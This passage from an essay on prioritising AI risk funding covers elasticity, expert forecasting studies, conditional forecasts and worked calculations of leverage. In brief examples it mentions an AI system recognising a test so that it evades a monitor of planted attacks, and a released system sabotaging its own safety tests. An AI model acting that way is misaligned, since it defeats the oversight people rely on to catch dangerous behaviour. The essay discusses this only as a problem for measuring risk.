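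They divided the turtles' lives into seven stages and used a preliminary table of survival and breeding rates to calculate how fast the population would grow or shrink. They then worked out the elasticity of each rate, the proportional measure of importance used earlier for AI risk models, and simulated several improvements. Recalculating two of these from the published rates gives:

| Scenario | Yearly change in the population |
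|---|---|
| Published rates | −5.5% |
| Every egg and hatchling survives its first year | −3.5% |
| Yearly survival of large juveniles rises from 68 to 77% | +0.3% |

The population would still shrink even if every egg and hatchling survived. The model already assumed that 67 per cent survived the first year, so full protection could increase the number of survivors by only half. Turtles spend about eight years as large juveniles, so a 14 per cent increase in annual survival at that stage would nearly triple the number that survive it.

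Shrimp trawlers were drowning many turtles of this size. A known remedy was the turtle excluder device, a grid in the net that lets shrimp through and guides turtles to an opening. The American government issued its first rules requiring the devices in 1987, the same year as the paper, so the rules weren't simply a result of it. But the model gave their supporters a strong argument in the long dispute with the fishing industry that followed.

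The devices' effect on loggerheads is harder to judge. Nest counts in Florida rose during the 1990s, fell by more than 40 per cent between 1998 and 2007, and then recovered. Young turtles saved from a net take years to start nesting, so any benefit would have appeared late. The early devices also had openings too small for many of the larger loggerheads, a flaw the government corrected only in 2003. Ocean conditions affect the counts too, and *Historical versus Contemporary Climate Forcing on the Annual Nesting Variability* studies climate as a cause of their variation. *Marine mammals and sea turtles listed under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* found that six of eight American sea turtle populations grew significantly after gaining legal protection. Its examples of growth are green, hawksbill, Kemp's ridley and leatherback turtles, not loggerheads, and legal protection involves much more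 than changes to nets.

The turtle model is therefore better supported as a calculation than as a forecast. Biologists could measure survival, count nests every year and revise the model, but after decades they still can't easily separate the effect of one policy from the effects of other factors.

The calculation also left out cost. *Accounting for Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models* (Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) added the cost of changing each rate and applied the method to two Australian animals. For the helmeted honeyeater, an endangered bird, elasticity alone ranked adult survival first, but protecting nests was the best use of money once costs were included. For koalas, whose numbers managers in some places wanted to reduce, elasticity again ranked survival first, but the cheapest plan combined changes to survival and breeding. A more detailed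 simulation of the honeyeater also supported protecting nests, though this check did not compare the two policies in real populations.

Costs could also change the advice about turtles. In the recalculation, saving every egg and hatchling adds 2 percentage points to yearly growth, while the improvement for juveniles adds nearly 6. If the work on eggs cost less than about a third as much, it would add more growth per dollar. But with that work alone, the population would still decline towards extinction. When a goal has a threshold, such as a population that stops shrinking, the option with the largest gain per dollar may be unable to reach it alone.

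### Can experts predict what will work?

Elasticities come from a model, but tractability usually depends on someone's prediction of what a programme will achieve. Two large experiments that tested such predictions had opposite results.

In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed the four-week programmes. About 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 per cent. The best one gave people a tiny extra reward for returning after a missed workout. Only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks.

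The researchers also asked public health professors, professionals in applied behavioural science and members of the public to predict the results. Their forecasts had almost no correlation with what happened, so a funder who ranked the programmes by expert opinion would have done about as well choosing at random.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reported a much more encouraging result. Thousands of people recruited online spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys to score points, under different forms of pay or encouragement. The researchers asked 208 academic experts to forecast the average score in 15 of these treatments. The experts' average forecast correlated at about 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. It missed by about 94 points on average, in a task where people scored about 1,500 without extra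 pay and nearly 2,200 with the highest rate.

Expertise doesn't explain the contrast well. DellaVigna and Pope found that non-experts ranked the treatments about as well as experts, and that senior or highly cited academics were no more accurate than others. The gym forecasters included professionals who worked on changing behaviour.

Chance in the measured results could explain part of the forecasters' near-zero correlation. If half the variation between the gym programmes' measured effects were sampling error, a forecaster who knew every true effect would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. But 0.71 is far above zero, so the forecasters must have missed most of the real differences too.

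The choice of treatments probably mattered more. DellaVigna and Pope included no pay, very low pay and several kinds of encouragement, so some treatments were bound to do much better than others. Each gym programme was expected to work by a team of scientists, and many shared the same reminders, plans and small rewards. Predicting that ten cents motivates people more than nothing is easier than predicting which of two sensible reward schemes will bring more people back to the gym.

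Before making their forecasts, the experts in the key-pressing study also learned the results of three treatments, including the one without extra pay and the one with the highest pay rate. These results gave everyone the same idea of how much effort was normal and how far money could raise it, much as a standard sound gives listeners a common reference in studies of loudness.

Averaging worked well for DellaVigna and Pope because individual experts erred in different directions. It couldn't make the gym forecasts useful, because an average contains useful information only if at least some of the individual opinions do.

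### What transfers to AI risk

A funder choosing among AI projects is usually in a situation more like the gym study than the key-pressing task. People have discarded the worst ideas before the list reaches a panel, and the remaining proposals all have capable supporters. Expert scores might still separate strong candidates from weak ones in a long, unfiltered list. Among finalists, giving several small grants and seeing which projects make progress may achieve more than spending more on scoring.

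The health research exercises suggest that AI surveys should use much larger panels than they have so far. The smallest panel that Yoshida and colleagues simulated had 15 experts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had about five for each research area. A second panel with a different background, perhaps engineers at AI companies or officials who would have to use the results, would show whether the priorities are common across the field or particular to the people who answered.

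Conservationists could check a parameter's importance against yearly population counts, which isn't possible for an existential catastrophe because it would happen at most once. The survival rates in the turtle model were uncertain, but they described events that biologists could observe. Several premises in Carlsmith's chain, by contrast, concern systems that didn't exist when he wrote and a loss of control that has never happened. Smaller harms, such as fraud or security breaches, occur often enough to provide some data, but these data help estimate the larger risk only to the extent that the same causes produce both.

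Tractability is easier to test, because a funder can observe whether a programme changes something without waiting for a disaster. For example, researchers could ask experts to predict how many planted attacks each of two methods for monitoring AI agents will catch, giving them the results of one or two earlier trials as a reference. They could then test both methods on agents running the same model, and repeat the exercise with the next model. After a few rounds, they would know which experts' predictions about monitoring were reliable.

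The difficulty is that researchers can only measure proxies for the parameters in an AI risk model. Health educators have a milder version of this problem when they measure people's intention to exercise rather than how much they exercise. A monitor that catches planted attacks may miss attacks by a more capable system that recognises the test, and the programme would then have improved the score without lowering the risk. AI also changes so quickly that a result about monitoring this year's models may be out of date before anyone can repeat the trial, and there are too few leading AI companies to assign half of them at random to a new safety policy.

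## Asking for changes in probability instead of scores

A funder can ask experts to estimate the probability of a harm as things stand, and then to estimate it again assuming that a particular event has happened or a policy has been adopted. The second estimate is called a conditional forecast. The difference between the two is a change in percentage points, the unit used to measure leverage, so nobody has to interpret a score of 4 or 85. The funder can also compare this change with an estimate for nuclear war or natural pandemics.

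### The risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The researchers asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, how that probability would change in 13 scenarios about what language models can do, and how far safeguards would reduce it again.

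| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions. The other is for large economies to require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. The fall could seem to be 1.1 points from the study's abstract, which mentions only 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent and leaves out the 1.25 per cent starting point.

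Even that figure needs care, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median change in individual estimates. Suppose the safeguards lower one expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, another's from 1.25 to 1.0, and a third's from 3 to 0.2. The medians are 1.25 and 0.4 per cent, as in the study, but the median expected reduction is only 0.25 percentage points.

The experts estimated the importance of the safeguards as a change in probability, but a funder would also need to know how likely the influenza scenario is and how hard it would be to bring the safeguards about. If the scenario has a 10 per cent probability, the safeguards remove 0.085 points through it, plus whatever they achieve in other scenarios. If ten million dollars spent on advocacy also raised the chance of getting both safeguards by 5 percentage points, its leverage through the influenza scenario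 would be about 0.004 points a year.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecasts described how they would react to such news, their median should have risen from 0.3 per cent towards 1.5 per cent. Nobody seems to have asked the same people again, but a different panel, surveyed later in 2025 about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, also had a median of 0.3 per cent. This is weak evidence because the panels differed, but it suggests people may change their minds less than they predict.

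### A laboratory trial that tested the forecasters

The later panel took part in an unusually direct test of expert judgement. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

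| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly all the forecasters expected the models to help, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the forecasts furthest from the result, though the differences between groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

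Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what risk they would estimate if somebody repeated the trial with newer models. The median answer was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did.

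These answers imply that each extra percentage point in the novices' success rate adds about 0.02 points of annual risk. That increase is the success rate's importance, as defined for AI risk models, and researchers can measure the rate itself. If a safeguard cut the rate from 25 to 15 per cent, annual risk would fall by about 0.2 points, based on the forecasters' figures. Nobody can yet check how much laboratory success raises the risk of epidemics, but researchers can run a trial to check whether the safeguard lowers the success rate, which is what a funder would be paying for.

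### Conditional trees

A funder first has to decide which conditions to ask about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Researchers asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which earlier events would change that estimate a lot. A tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

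They scored each question by its value of information, which here means how much uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average:

value of information = H(P) − q × H(P₁) − (1 − q) × H(P₀)

P is the current probability of extinction, q is the probability that the event happens, and P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of extinction if it does and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty. It is zero when a probability is 0 or 100 per cent and highest at 50:

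H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Dividing the value of information by H(P) gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 per cent. An event with a 20 per cent chance of happening would raise it to 30 per cent, and the event's absence would lower it to 5 per cent. Learning whether it will happen would remove 13.6 per cent of the uncertainty. Another event would raise the risk to 90 per cent but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, and asking about it would remove just 5.5 per cent. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) warns that other measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently.

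Eight superforecasters judged the questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective, which removed 6.3 per cent of the uncertainty. Views varied widely within each group, and one strong opinion could raise a question's rank.

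The first stage of the study suggests that screening parameters quickly can be unreliable. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. As a check, the researchers kept a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which both groups had placed in the bottom half. When the experts themselves judged the shortlist, they ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this ranking could be due to chance, but the stand-ins' scores were generally a poor guide to the experts' own.

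A high value of information doesn't make an event a good target for prevention. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in a tree to be causal, and many of the best questions are about warning signs. If AI systems started to block large numbers of people from voting or using their bank accounts, both groups would become more worried about extinction, but preventing that event might leave its cause in place.

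### Two futures for 24 risks

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* didn't rate tractability, but the study contains something close to such a rating. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

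They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In the first scenario, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the second, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

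| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely differs between these risks. It was 3.49 each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition, and 3.47 for centralisation of power. The fall in probability is more useful to a funder because it is closer to leverage. A terrible risk that nobody can reduce would have a high severity but no fall in probability.

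The change in probability still doesn't measure leverage, because neither scenario includes a budget. Suppose the measures against weapons would cost $90 billion and remove 9 points of risk, while those against some smaller risk would cost $10 billion and remove 4. Each billion spent on the smaller risk would then remove four times as many points. The researchers kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would influence people without meaning much to them. As they acknowledge, experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies. A funder can't tell which policy in a set reduces the risk, or what a small addition to it would achieve.

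*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers three explanations for why the probabilities of the larger risks fell more. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or there may be more probability to remove. The last column of the table adjusts for the third explanation, and competition between developers then stands out. But the scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, and in a race the hard part is getting them to do so. Experts could reasonably expect a large benefit from cooperation and still think a grant is unlikely to bring that cooperation about.

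MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, presents several of the experts' comments as views on tractability. One expert thought centralisation of power was especially persistent because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. Comments like this explain why a risk is hard to reduce and could help someone design a programme, but they don't show what any programme would achieve.

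### How to ask for leverage

A funder can fill these gaps by asking about a specific effort. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the parameter so that someone could measure it. "Misaligned deployment" is too vague. A better definition would be that, by the end of 2028, one of the five largest AI companies has released a system that independent testers then catch sabotaging its own safety tests.
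2. Fix the budget and the period, such as ten million dollars over two years, and describe what the money would pay for.
3. Ask for the parameter without the effort and with it, and then for a range for the difference. Experts should be free to answer that the effort would do harm.
4. Put the answers into the risk model and calculate the change in risk. If the effort moves several parameters, change them all together.
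5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the ranges, and report how often each effort comes out best.

The range for the difference matters because an expert can be unsure of a parameter but fairly sure how much a programme would change it. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a misaligned deployment at 30 to 70 per cent without a programme and at 26 to 66 per cent with it. Anyone who treats those ranges as independent would conclude that the programme's effect could be anywhere from a 32-point reduction to a 24-point increase. The expert may only have meant that the programme would lower the probability by about 4 points, whatever its true value.

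Experts may also object to the model itself. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to create one, so the organisers should show the experts a draft and let them change its steps before they give any numbers.

### When the larger estimate wins 63 per cent of the time

In an earlier example, spending ten million dollars on preventing a misaligned deployment lowered the risk by 0.4 points, and spending the same sum on containment lowered it by 0.25. Suppose those figures are medians, with 90 per cent intervals that extend a factor of five either way, from 0.08 to 2 points for prevention and from 0.05 to 1.25 for containment. Assume also that the errors are independent and lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the reductions follow a bell curve.

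The standard deviation of each logarithm is ln 5 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.98, because 90 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle. The difference between two independent logarithms has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 1.38. The medians of the logarithms differ by ln (0.4 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, which is 0.34 standard deviations of that difference. A bell curve has 63 per cent of its area below that point, so prevention has only about a 63 per cent chance of being the better choice.

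One median would have to be almost ten times the other for 95 per cent confidence. If better evidence narrowed both errors to a factor of two, the probability would rise to about 78 per cent. It would rise by about as much if the errors stayed large but had a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both estimates depend on the same guess about how dangerous AI is.

The probability that prevention is the best effort also falls quickly as the list gets longer. If prevention has a median of 0.4 points and nine other efforts have medians of 0.25, all with independent errors of a factor of five, the probability that prevention is the best of the ten is about 19 per cent. It is still more likely to be the best than any other effort, and a funder who has to choose today should choose it. But a table that only put it first would not show how likely it is that another effort is better.

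If we consider only the two efforts, the expected reduction is about 0.65 points for prevention and 0.40 for containment. Both are above the medians because large successes pull up the average. If the funder could find out in advance which effort would work better, the expected reduction would rise to about 0.81 points. This possible gain is a good reason to pay for a pilot of each before committing the whole sum.

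Unequal uncertainty can reverse the order. If containment were uncertain by a factor of ten instead of five, its expected reduction would be 0.67 points, slightly more than prevention's, although prevention would still have a 61 per cent chance of being better. But this estimate gives containment about a 1.6 per cent chance of removing more than 5 points, which is impossible because the whole risk in the example was 5 points. Capping both efforts at 5 points puts prevention ahead again, by 0.64 to 0.59. When the expected values are this close, the choice depends on extreme outcomes that no expert can estimate well.

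### Pairwise comparison and swing weighting

Some experts will refuse to give probabilities, and some lists are too long for the full procedure. Pairwise comparison asks much less of people. They see two efforts at a time and say which would reduce the risk more. Twenty efforts make 190 pairs, but each person can judge a few, and a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model combines the answers. It gives every effort a strength, chosen so that:

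chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Comparing efforts in pairs avoids differences in how people use a scale, and it exposes contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But the strengths estimated from these comparisons show how consistently people prefer an effort, not how much more it achieves. If judges' errors are like those in the worked case, 63 per cent of judges prefer prevention to containment. The ratio of the strengths is then 63 to 37, or 1.7, close to the true ratio of 1.6. If the judges were better informed and wrong only by a factor of two, about 78 per cent would prefer prevention, and the ratio of the strengths would rise to about 3.6, although the true ratio would still be 1.6.

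Swing weighting comes closer to measuring leverage. The organisers state how far ten million dollars would move each parameter and ask which of those changes would reduce the risk most. Raters give that change 100 points and score the others in proportion. In the worked case, prevention would get 100 and containment 62.5. If someone has carefully estimated that the change in prevention would cut risk by 0.4 points, the change in containment would cut it by 62.5% of that, or 0.25 points. The same calculation would convert the other scores.

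Swing weighting replaces the risk model but not the estimates of tractability, because the organisers must first find out how far the money would move each parameter. It suits a funder who has reasonable estimates of what programmes achieve but no risk model that experts accept. Pairwise comparison suits a funder who wants to shorten a long list. To choose between AI and another cause, the funder needs at least one estimate in percentage points of risk, which neither method produces by itself.

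### Small probabilities

People find it hard to tell a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that experts worried about AI gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

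Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with a person's other forecasts, and often they aren't. If the risk is 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent when some condition holds, the condition can't be more than 20 per cent likely, because otherwise it would account for more than the whole risk. Many forecasters in the conditional trees study struggled at first to avoid contradictions like this, although the survey software checked their answers and prompted them to revise.

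It helps to ask what proportion of the risk a programme would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent may agree that a programme would remove a tenth of it. They would disagree about whether that is a reduction of 2 percentage points or 0.012, and so about whether to fund AI safety or something else, but they could rank AI programmes in the same order. It also helps to ask about parameters closer to ordinary experience, such as how many planted attacks a monitor would miss, and to use the model to calculate the small probability.

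### Conditional forecasts and causes

A forecast of the risk given a policy can mislead about the policy's effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2 per cent risk of an epidemic, or calm, with a 0.2 per cent risk. Mandatory screening of orders for genetic material would halve the risk in either case. But governments are more likely to require screening when they see danger, so they do so in 80 per cent of dangerous worlds and 20 per cent of calm ones. The risk is then 0.82 per cent given screening and 0.56 per cent without it. Perfectly accurate forecasts would therefore make screening look harmful, even though it halves the risk.

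The Forecasting Research Institute's study reduced this problem by setting a fixed level of AI capability before asking about safeguards. Respondents couldn't treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become more capable, though they could still treat them as a sign of public alarm. Organisers can go further by asking people to imagine that a lottery decided whether the policy was adopted. The lottery's result doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is, so any difference between the forecasts with and without the policy must come from the policy. People may not follow this instruction perfectly, but it at least makes the question clear.

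### Checking the forecasts, and paying for them

Most conditional forecasts will never be settled, because the condition has to come true first. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. A year without an epidemic is slightly more likely if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent than if it is 1.5 per cent, but it would take about 190 such years to favour the lower figure by ten to one. The questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where the public can forecast some of the study's best indicators of extinction, run until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues accept that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, or at forecasts decades ahead.

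This is a weaker objection to the procedure than it seems, because forecasts of the parameters are easier to check. For example, the laboratory trial settled its question about novices within months.

A stronger objection is that estimating changes in probability takes much longer than giving a rating from 1 to 5, which takes seconds. The conditional trees project ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It asked superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours in total. The experts had so little time that the researchers gave them only three or six questions.

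Language models might eventually do some of this work. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose questions that would help predict 293 real events, and measured how far prices on a betting market moved when each answer became known. More capable models proposed better questions, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline based on random timing. For now, a funder who wants informative questions probably has to pay people to find them.

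Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the grant. In the worked case, $10 million produces an expected reduction of about 0.65 points, so spending $100,000 of it on a study gives up roughly 0.0065 points. Knowing for certain which effort was better would add 0.16 points, so the study would make up for that loss if it provided about a twenty-fifth of this gain. For a $200,000 grant, the same study would take half the budget, and a rough score followed by a few conversations would be more sensible.
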